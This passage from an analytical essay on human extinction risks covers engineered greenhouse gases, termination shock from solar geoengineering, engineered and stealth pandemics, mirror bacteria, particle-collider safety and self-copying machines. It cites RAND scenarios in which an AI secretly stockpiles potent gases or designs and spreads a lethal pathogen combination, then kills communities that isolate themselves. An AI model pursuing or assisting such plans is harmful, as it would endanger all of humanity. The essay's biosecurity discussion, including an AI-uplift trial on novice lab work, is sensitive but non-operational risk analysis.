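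Vermeer compared the mass with the world's annual plastic production, which is greater. The comparison shows that heavy industry can handle such quantities, but it makes the task look too easy because the industry that makes these gases is tiny. Sulphur hexafluoride, which insulates electrical equipment, is one of the most potent of them. Atmospheric measurements suggest that the world emitted about 9,000 tonnes of it in 2018. At that rate, emitting 300 megatons would take more than 30,000 years. The world makes much more of the fluorinated gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, but even at a million tonnes a year, 300 megatons would take three centuries, and most of those gases break down within decades.

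Anyone attempting this would therefore have to build an industry hundreds or thousands of times larger than the present one, with the mines, power stations and shipping to supply it. Past experience suggests they couldn't hide it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and they soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. They took several years to notice, but 300 megatons is more than 20,000 times that annual increase.

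In RAND's scenario, the gas is stored secretly and released all at once at the end to avoid detection. But the factories would still be visible, and they would leak. A 1 percent leak would release 3 million tonnes, over 200 times the yearly emissions that led to the CFC-11's detection. An AI or a government that already controlled the industrial world, as the Existential Risk Observatory imagines, would not need to hide the factories, because nobody could stop the project. The gas scenario is therefore more convincing as something a secure ruler could do than as a surprise attack.

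### If sunlight reflection stopped

Governments might also alter the climate to protect people. The usual proposal is to spray tiny particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. The greenhouse gases would remain, and if people kept emitting them, the warming masked by the particles would grow. If the spraying then stopped for good, temperatures would jump within a decade or so towards where they would have been without it, an effect called termination shock. The main danger is the speed, because crops, wildlife and cities would have years rather than generations to adjust.

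Some researchers claim that this could end in extinction, but only as part of what they call a double catastrophe. A war or pandemic first causes society to collapse, which stops the spraying. Rapid warming then hits people who have already lost their governments, trade and medicine. The researchers include extinction among the plausible worst cases but admit that the outcome is hard to predict. If the first disaster were a nuclear war, its soot might offset the warming for a few years, and the survivors would then go from severe cold to severe heat.

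A great deal would have to go wrong for a sudden end to the spraying to kill everyone. A small programme would hide only a little warming, so temperatures would not rise much when it ended. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that even if a large programme stopped, countries would have several months to restart the spraying before temperatures rose much, and that any of several countries could do it. Their argument is persuasive if the cause is a political quarrel or an attack on a few airfields, but it doesn't cover the double catastrophe, in which nobody is left with the aircraft or the organisation to restart the spraying. Even then, the warming would have to make the whole world uninhabitable, and it could not go much beyond what the greenhouse gases would have caused without the spraying.

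The danger of ordinary climate change is therefore the relevant upper limit, and researchers disagree about how high it is. What We Owe the Future's *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023) divides the problem into how much people emit, how much warming follows, and what the warming does, all of which are uncertain. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed the uncertainty about the second, and now expects a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the world by 2.5 to 4 °C. But in one model, low clouds over the oceans break up at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level, and this adds another 8 °C. The philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless concluded in *The Precipice* (2020) that the direct risk of extinction is very low, and Vermeer expects that people would move to the poles if they had to. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) object in *Climate Endgame*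 that the worst cases are "a dangerously underexplored topic", and that climate change could also make other disasters worse. Both positions can be right. Nobody has yet described convincingly how heat alone, the risk Ord considers, would kill everyone at the levels of warming that people are likely to cause. Kemp and colleagues are mostly pointing to what scientists have not studied, which is a good reason to study it but not evidence that extinction is likely.

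## Could an engineered organism kill everyone?

An infectious disease multiplies as it spreads, so a release in one city could in principle reach billions of people. No natural disease has come close to ending the human species. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. In one of the worst cases on record, the indigenous population of the Americas fell by about 90 percent, to about six million, in little more than a century after 1492, according to a 2019 estimate by Alexander Koch and colleagues. Diseases from Europe caused most of those deaths, and war, famine and forced labour contributed.

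Disease rarely wipes out other species either. It played a part in about 4 percent of the species extinctions recorded since 1500. Species that are already rare or live in only one place are the most vulnerable. For example, two kinds of rat that lived only on Christmas Island apparently died out from a parasite brought by ship rats. Australia's rabbits, which lived across much of the continent, survived a virus released against them in 1950, even though it at first killed more than 99 percent of those it infected. Milder strains soon took over because rabbits that lived longer passed on more virus. The survivors' young also inherited some resistance.

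To end humanity, a natural disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill almost everyone it reached. These two properties often conflict, because people who quickly die or become bedridden meet fewer others, although a disease that kills late can spread freely first. A designer could also choose a combination of properties that evolution would not favour, so the history of natural diseases, which is good evidence about natural pandemics, is much weaker evidence about engineered ones.

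### How many people would an epidemic miss?

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is with a number called R0, the average number of people whom one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. Suppose that everyone in the world mixes at random and nobody catches the disease twice. The share of people who escape infection, s, then satisfies the "final-size" equation:

s = exp(−R0 × (1 − s))

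Here exp is the exponential function. If R0 is 10, each infected person has enough contact with others to infect ten of them. Nearly everybody catches the disease, so the average person has about ten exposures. But the exposures fall at random, so some people have fifteen, some have four, and about 1 in 22,000 (0.0045 percent) has none. That is roughly 370,000 people out of 8.2 billion.

So even a disease that killed everyone it infected would leave several times as many people as the highest estimate of a minimum viable population, though they would be thinly scattered.

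The number falls very quickly as R0 rises.

| R0 | Share who escape infection | People who escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 490 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 57 million |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 370,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 2,500 |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 17 |

Most estimates suggest that, in a population with no immunity, each person with the original COVID-19 virus would infect around 3 others on average. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, estimates are usually 12 to 18. If everyone in the world were equally likely to meet everyone else, a disease as contagious as measles and always fatal could leave too few people for humanity to survive. But it would have to kill practically everyone it infected, since even a death rate of 99 percent would leave about 82 million people alive.

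### What isolation adds

The assumption of random mixing makes it much easier for the disease to reach everyone. People mostly meet their neighbours, and some communities have little contact with outsiders. In a place that no infected person reaches, s is 1, however contagious the disease is. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine on arriving ships, and nobody there died of the influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where a ship brought the disease, about a fifth of the population died.

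The equation leaves out other things that would save people. Frightened people stay at home, which lowers the number each patient infects. People also differ in how many others they meet and how susceptible they are, so an epidemic infects the most exposed first and tends to miss more of the rest than the equation predicts. But the equation describes only a single epidemic, and the disease could infect survivors later if it persisted in animals or if immunity faded. The equation also doesn't count people who die because the hospitals are full or the food has run out.

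Several diseases at once would be more dangerous than one. A RAND team that studied how an AI could kill everyone concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with a lethality of nearly 100 percent, and that an AI could spread it rapidly around the world. Michael Vermeer explained in Scientific American that the main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The AI would have to infect them or kill them by other means.

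The final-size equation shows why isolation matters so much in that scenario. If two diseases with an R0 of 10 spread independently through a perfectly mixed world, the chance of escaping both would be 1 in 22,000 squared, which would leave about 17 people. But islanders who had no visitors would still escape both. RAND's finding about lethality is a judgement about what a designer could achieve, and nobody can responsibly test it.

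### Wildfire and stealth

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a pandemic could bring down society. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a very lethal and contagious disease spreads in plain sight. Most people can shelter at home, but only while others keep supplying food, water, power and policing. If too many of these essential workers die, or stay away for fear of infecting their families, households run out of supplies. People then go out to find more, catch the disease and spread it, which disrupts the services further. Fear could have this effect even while cases were falling.

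Medicine would probably come too late. Gopal and colleagues point out that the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected a quarter of North Americans and nearly half of Europeans within 100 days of its discovery. The American government's most ambitious plan is to have vaccines widely available within 130 days. Ordinary masks don't give enough protection either. N95 masks should block 95 percent of particles, but in practice blocked 79 to 90 percent of coronavirus particles when people wore them correctly, and less when they wore them loosely. The paper's main proposal is to give essential workers much better protective equipment before a pandemic begins.

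In a "stealth" pandemic, the infection causes mild symptoms or none for years, as HIV does, but spreads about as fast as COVID-19. Most of humanity is infected before anyone starts to die. Nobody would be looking for such a virus now, because doctors rarely sequence the viruses of patients with colds. The proposed defence is to routinely sequence all the genetic material in samples, which could show that something new was spreading before it made anybody ill.

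The paper claims only that both scenarios would end in the collapse of society. It estimates, for example, that 3 billion people would starve if the workers who make and distribute fertiliser were lost, but that would leave billions alive. The stealth pandemic is the more worrying route to extinction, because people would have no reason to hide until it was too late, whereas a wildfire pandemic would give every remote community a reason to close its harbour.

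Even so, the stealth pandemic would have to overcome other obstacles to cause extinction. A few groups, such as some tribes in the Amazon, avoid outsiders whether or not there is a disease. Some infected people would probably survive. Fewer than 1 percent of people with HIV control the virus without treatment, but even half a percent of humanity is 41 million people. The long delay would also give scientists time to look for a treatment after the first deaths, and people could keep having children. The paper doesn't argue that a disease could overcome all these obstacles. Experts disagree widely about the risk, and Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century is at the high end.

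### A cult with money and scientists

Very few groups have tried to cause mass death with biological weapons. The best-studied is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s. He prophesied a war that would end the present world, and later taught that killing people could save their souls. By the mid-1990s he had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put the group's wealth at hundreds of millions of dollars. His followers included scientists, who worked in secret for several years in their own laboratories.

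Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. Members sprayed bacteria in and around Tokyo several times, but no one is confirmed to have fallen ill. In at least one of the attacks, the strain was harmless. The group's chemical weapons were more effective, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed at least 13 people and injured thousands. Police then arrested the leaders, and Japan executed the founder, Shoko Asahara, in 2018. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members, concluded in 2011 that the chemical programme had been more capable than the attacks suggested, but they also judged the biological programme a failure.

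Aum's failure shows that money, time and scientific training are not enough. It is weaker evidence about what a more skilful group could do, especially decades later with better tools. Aum also may not be a good model of omnicide, because Asahara expected his followers to survive the final war and build a new society. A disease that spared nobody would have defeated his purpose. The same is true of states, which have had far larger programmes. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after signing the treaty banning them, but it wanted its own population to live.

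### Can AI make up for missing skill?

AI systems might supply some of the expertise that a group like Aum lacked. Language models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes better than experts, but such tests don't measure whether a beginner could follow their advice in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far on whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus. A random half could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions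 over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful. But people with AI tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

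The trial was too small to answer the question because the tasks were harder than its planners expected. They had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence for or against a moderate one.

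It was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their materials. The models are now more than a year out of date. The participants were also beginners, and a trained biologist would be better at spotting wrong answers and asking the right follow-up questions.

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments overestimate the need for tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people normally learn from a teacher. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built a bomb, which shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without a teacher. But making explosives takes different skills from biological work, and Aum's chemists succeeded where its biologists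 failed.

AI companies set their own thresholds for this risk. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and Anthropic has a similar level for models that could help people with a basic technical background. In 2025 both companies began applying the stricter safeguards for those levels to new models. They said they could no longer rule out that a novice could succeed with a model's help, though neither claimed to have shown it. Both made the same judgement about new models in February 2026. OpenAI's next level up is more relevant to extinction, because a known disease would leave a great many survivors, and that level covers models that could help experts create a new and highly dangerous threat.

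### Accidental releases

Accidents have done more harm than Aum's biologists did. In April 1979 a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released bacterial spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, but after the Soviet Union fell, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues reported that almost all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day.

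The disease did not spread from person to person, so the deaths stopped once the people who had breathed in the spores had died or recovered. A contagious organism could have spread much further. Gopal and colleagues mention a 1971 outbreak in the Soviet town of Aralsk, from a strain that may have been developed as a weapon. It spread through vaccinated people and killed all three unvaccinated patients. The authorities contained it with quarantine and mass vaccination. The outbreak's origin is still disputed, so it is weaker evidence of an accident than Sverdlovsk.

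Laboratory accidents happen regularly, but one could cause human extinction only if the laboratory already held an organism capable of it. Hardly anyone has a reason to make such an organism as a weapon. Until recently, though, some scientists with peaceful aims hoped to make a kind of organism that might do comparable harm.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality. The two forms contain the same atoms with the same connections, but one can't replace the other, just as a left hand doesn't fit a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, people can taste left-handed glucose but get no energy from it.

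A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution couldn't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. A laboratory might one day make one. A few researchers had this as a long-term goal, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs.

In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had shared that goal, urged everyone not to pursue it. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argued that the immune system might largely miss such an organism. Immune cells recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. They then cut up the bacterial proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary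 bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the body clears them. If it couldn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host.

For similar reasons, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. With few natural enemies, mirror bacteria might spread through soil and water like an invasive species. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

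Isolation would protect people less from mirror bacteria than from a pandemic spread by humans. Quarantine protected American Samoa because people carried the influenza, but mirror bacteria could arrive on a bird and then live in the soil, and they might kill crops as well as people. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people in some places, but nobody could treat a whole planet's soil. Still, lethal infections in a substantial fraction of species wouldn't necessarily kill every human, and the paper doesn't claim that they would.

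Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so nobody has seen how one behaves. It might starve, since most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. It might also be bad at causing disease. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report, British scientific advisers have noted that a mirror structure could hamper infection as well as help the organism evade the immune system. Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough, outdoors and inside the body, for ordinary bacteria to grow on. They also argue that an organism the immune system failed to clear might not need special adaptations for infection. The main uncertainty is how badly the immune system would fail, which experiments with single molecules can only partly settle.

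The obvious safeguard is to make the bacteria dependent on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory. This would help prevent accidents, although evolution or human error might defeat it. It would do little to prevent misuse, because once someone had made a safe version, removing the safeguard would be comparatively easy. The 2024 paper estimated that the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away, and two of its authors later wrote in Think Global Health that it could take 10 to 30 years. At that time nobody had built even an ordinary bacterium entirely from non-living parts.

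Scientists have responded unusually quickly. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Two contributors to Think Global Health knew of nobody still working towards it. John Glass, a synthetic biologist and one of the 38, said in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) that "pretty much everyone agrees" it is a very bad idea.

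There is less agreement about how large the danger is and what to restrict. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a September 2025 workshop in Washington where participants disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature and how the immune system would respond. One said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Some wanted clear technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the risks, while one participant thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing them. The workshop was not meant to reach a consensus and made no recommendations.

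*Mirror Life*, a policy brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, advises countries to agree on international guardrails well before anyone can make a mirror organism. Neither that advice nor the Asilomar statement is binding. In August 2026 a RAND report found that people recognised mirror biology as a problem for governments but were making no concerted effort to govern it, according to a summary in Society Speaks' *Mirror Biology Research* (2026). Any rules will have to distinguish mirror organisms from mirror molecules, because Adamala and colleagues want research on mirror drugs to continue, and some advances in that research would also make a mirror bacterium easier to build.

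## Could a physics experiment or a self-copying machine destroy the world by accident?

If a particle collider destroyed the planet, nobody would survive, even in refuges or on remote islands, whereas mirror bacteria might leave some people alive. The only defence against a collider accident would be to make sure that it couldn't happen.

A collider accelerates subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light, then smashes them together head-on. Two machines have caused most of the worry. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, began colliding protons in 2009. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues note in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that each proton collision releases only about as much energy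 as two mosquitoes colliding. But that energy is concentrated in a space far smaller than an atom, which could in principle produce something new.

### Three feared accidents

The best-known fear is a black hole that sinks into the Earth and swallows it. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, a collider can't make one, because gravity between particles is far too weak. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues used a measure of gravity's strength that equals 1 for a black hole. Even on very generous assumptions, the value for a RHIC collision was 10⁻²², which is ten billion trillion times smaller. In some theories, though, space has extra dimensions too small to notice, and gravity is much stronger at very short distances. If so, the LHC might make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking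 predicted, but nobody has observed a black hole evaporating.

The second fear concerns strange matter, a hypothetical substance. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down, and strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark. Physicists call a small lump of it a strangelet. If strange matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert each nucleus it touched and grow until the whole Earth was strange matter. Nuclei have a positive charge, so a positive strangelet would repel them, and only a negative one would be dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues concluded that a disaster would also require strange matter to be stable in bulk, strangelets to last long enough, and a collision to be able to make them. They considered each of these conditions unlikely.

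The third is the vacuum decay that Bostrom described, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state. Very pure water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and ice then spreads through it. The standard theory of particle physics suggests that empty space is in a similar state, according to Strumia (2023) in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*. Setting off the change would take roughly a thousand overlapping Higgs bosons, each with enormous energy. Strumia calculated that even extremely energetic collisions are hardly more likely to produce that arrangement than the vacuum is to decay by itself.

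### The cosmic-ray argument

Fast particles from space, called cosmic rays, have been colliding with each other and with planets and stars for billions of years, some at energies far higher than any collider can reach. If such collisions could cause a disaster, one should have happened already.

Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, applied this argument to vacuum decay. A bubble of new vacuum would expand at close to the speed of light, so one that started anywhere in our past light cone (the places and times from which light could have reached us) would have destroyed us by now. They estimated that this region had survived about 100,000 collisions at more than seven million times the LHC's design energy. As Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability*, that paper dealt with elementary particles, and he extended the argument to heavy nuclei in 1984. Jaffe and colleagues updated his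 figures by comparing about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions between iron nuclei with the 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions planned for RHIC. They concluded that the chance of vacuum decay over the machine's lifetime was below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold, which are much rarer in cosmic rays, they got a limit of 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Our survival is weaker evidence than these numbers suggest, because nobody would be around to notice the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, observed that even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region every 10,000 years, any remaining observers would still find themselves in a region that had escaped. They therefore based their estimate on when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that a habitable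 planet faces at most about one such disaster in a billion years.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that this reasoning contains a fundamental error. If disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, early and late planets have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so the Earth's late start is no evidence of safety. The reasoning works only if the same disasters also stop planets from forming. Vacuum decay would do that, so the objection is less damaging for vacuum decay than for the other two accidents. Astronomers can look for evidence of those two at other stars, because we would have survived the destruction of those stars.

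When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus in the Moon, any strangelet or black hole it makes keeps moving at high speed and may break up or fly straight through. In a collider, the two beams meet head-on, so the product can be almost at rest and might settle into the Earth. The Moon's survival is therefore reassuring about strangelets only if some of those made there would have stopped inside it intact.

### What the RHIC bounds meant

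The strangelet scare began in 1999, when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure a magazine's readers that RHIC could not credibly make a black hole, but added that it might make strangelets, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009). Brookhaven's director then commissioned the review by Jaffe and colleagues, who included Wilczek. They calculated that iron nuclei had collided on the Moon about 10²⁸ times, at energies comparable to those of earlier accelerators, without turning the Moon into strange matter.

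Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, based their argument on stars instead. Some cosmic rays collide with each other in space and leave slow products, which eventually end up in new stars. A dangerous strangelet would convert its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this could happen. The argument avoids the problem of speed, but it doesn't rule out a dangerous strangelet that decays before it can reach a star. One that lasted for a second might still do damage in a laboratory.

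The physicist Adrian Kent objected to what both groups said about their results. The table gives the upper limits the groups calculated for RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The last column shows each limit multiplied by the world population of about 6 billion, as Kent (2003) did in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*.

| Basis of the limit | Highest probability of disaster it allows | Expected deaths at that probability |
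|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, rapid destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in 1 million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The first version of the Brookhaven review called even an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk "a comfortable margin of error". The limit was later recalculated as 1 in 100,000. Dar and colleagues wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their limit was 2 in 100 million per decade, which over 50 million decades allows an average of one destroyed Earth. De Rujula reportedly called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population. Kent replied that RHIC would never have received permission if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected loss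 is at least as bad.

Kent compared these limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which treat a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people as unacceptable. Applied consistently, that standard would require the yearly risk of killing everybody to be well below 10⁻¹⁵, even without counting future generations. He acknowledged that physicists might accept a somewhat higher risk for the benefits of new knowledge. Some people preferred to compare the risk with that of a large asteroid impact, which Kent put at roughly 1 in a billion per year, but he saw no reason why the asteroid risk should justify adding another.

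All the figures in the table are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk could be zero. Kent's criticism also did not affect the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. After he complained, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring comments and stressed that their case rested on that theory. This was a better argument, but Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the earlier one.

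### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN's safety review for the LHC considered in more detail how fast the collision products would move. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun. Most black holes made this way would have an electric charge, which would slow them until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. The remaining case is a stable, neutral black hole, which could pass through the Earth, though known physics gives no consistent way for a black hole to lose its charge without also evaporating.

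Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, nevertheless assumed that such objects exist and asked how fast they would grow. The growth rate depends on the distance below which extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole could not grow significantly inside the Earth before the Sun died. If it is more, the Earth might be in danger, but so would white dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, which can stop even a fast, neutral black hole. Astronomers see such stars that are at least a billion years old, so Giddings and Mangano ruled out stable black holes for any distance above about 1.5 nanometres. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. The result is more convincing because they assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest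 possible in the stars.

Ellis and colleagues assessed the strangelet risk using measurements from RHIC, whose collisions had behaved like a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. They compared the chance of a strangelet forming there to that of an ice cube forming in a furnace. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot, with the necessary particles less densely packed, so they should produce even fewer strangelets than RHIC's.

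Four of the five members of the LHC review group worked at CERN, although Kent had asked for the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Working at CERN doesn't make them wrong. A more powerful collider would need its own analysis, and *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) begins one for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy.

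### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). It is hard to believe any argument that much. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. A safety report gives the probability of disaster if its reasoning is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to add the cases in which it isn't:

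P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(disaster | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

In an invented example, a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a trillion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred thousand times larger than the report's figure. Further calculations that lowered the report's figure would hardly change the total risk, so it would be more useful to check the argument.

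A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a fair estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The argument from the stars for RHIC's safety had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

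The formula's weakness is that it doesn't supply the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. Lowering that figure in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a billion shrinks the second term to 1 in a trillion, no bigger than the first. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what the value should be, but think it would be bold to assume a tiny one without a good reason.

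The chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed may be low, because most mistakes in such an argument don't create a danger. For example, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) reports that later work in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's claim that colliders of the time could not make black holes. But a black hole would still have had to be stable, become neutral and grow quickly to do any harm. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for making several arguments, so that if one fails, the next still offers some protection. But the arguments rely on some of the same physics, so they could fail together, like the three layers of defence against extinction.

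The formula shows that nobody can honestly claim the probability of disaster is as low as 10⁻⁴⁰, but it can't show that colliders are dangerous. The years that RHIC and the LHC have run without incident are good evidence against a risk of 1 in 10 per year, but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in a million.

### Machines that copy themselves

A runaway self-copying machine would need no new physics, since bacteria already copy themselves, some of them every 20 minutes. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. An assembler that could build anything could also build another assembler. If such machines escaped and could live on ordinary plants and soil, they might turn the living world into copies of themselves, an outcome now known as "grey goo".

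Drexler imagined a machine that could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be nearly 69 billion machines, which could still be invisible if each were small enough. Suppose each weighed 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, an invented but plausible figure. After 107 doublings, or about 30 hours, their total mass would match the dry mass of all life on Earth, roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms.

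This calculation assumes unlimited food and energy, and machines that never wear out. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, consider the last assumption unrealistic. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) lists other limits, including how fast the machines could spread, whether they could find the right chemical elements, and how readily people would stop them. Freitas assumed that the machines would need about 100 megajoules to process each kilogram of material.

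That figure alone rules out the 30-hour version. Processing all living matter would take about 10²³ joules. Burning the material would supply only about a fifth of that, and the Earth takes about ten days to absorb that much energy from the Sun. Almost all the energy would end up as heat. During the last 1,000-second doubling in Drexler's scenario, the machines would have to give off heat about 400 times as fast as the Earth absorbs it from the Sun, and would presumably be destroyed by it. If the process took two years, it would still produce heat about 80 times as fast as human energy use does now, so satellites would probably detect it. Slower machines would run cooler, but people would have more time to find and destroy them.

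These limits protect the living world better than they protect people, because humans would starve long before the machines had eaten everything. Crops are only about 2 percent of living matter, so machines that ate only crops would release about 2 percent as much heat as machines that ate everything. Farmers would notice their fields disappearing even if satellites didn't detect the heat.

The more important question is why anyone would build a machine that could survive in the wild. Drexler came to think that useful manufacturing didn't need one. He and Chris Phoenix argued in the 2004 paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" that systems that don't copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient (Drexler 2004, *You have been 'grey gooed'*). A factory with fixed tools doesn't need to move around, find its own fuel and raw materials, or carry a full set of its own plans. Engineers who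 did want machines to copy themselves could make them depend on a rare chemical, as Bostrom noted, or on broadcast instructions, as Freitas and Merkle describe.

This makes an accident much less likely, since a single fault can't turn an ordinary factory into a self-copying machine that forages for materials, but someone could still build such a machine on purpose.

In 2026 the question is still theoretical. Researchers can move single atoms with the tip of a microscope and fold DNA into simple moving machines, but no laboratory has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can copy itself from raw materials. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that clusters of frog cells could sweep loose cells into new clusters, but the researchers had to supply the loose cells, and the copying stopped after a few generations. Even if an AI system sped up the work, someone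 would still have to make the first assembler with much cruder tools. A mirror bacterium would not need an assembler, because cells can already copy themselves by dividing.

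## How could people and institutions using AI bring about extinction?

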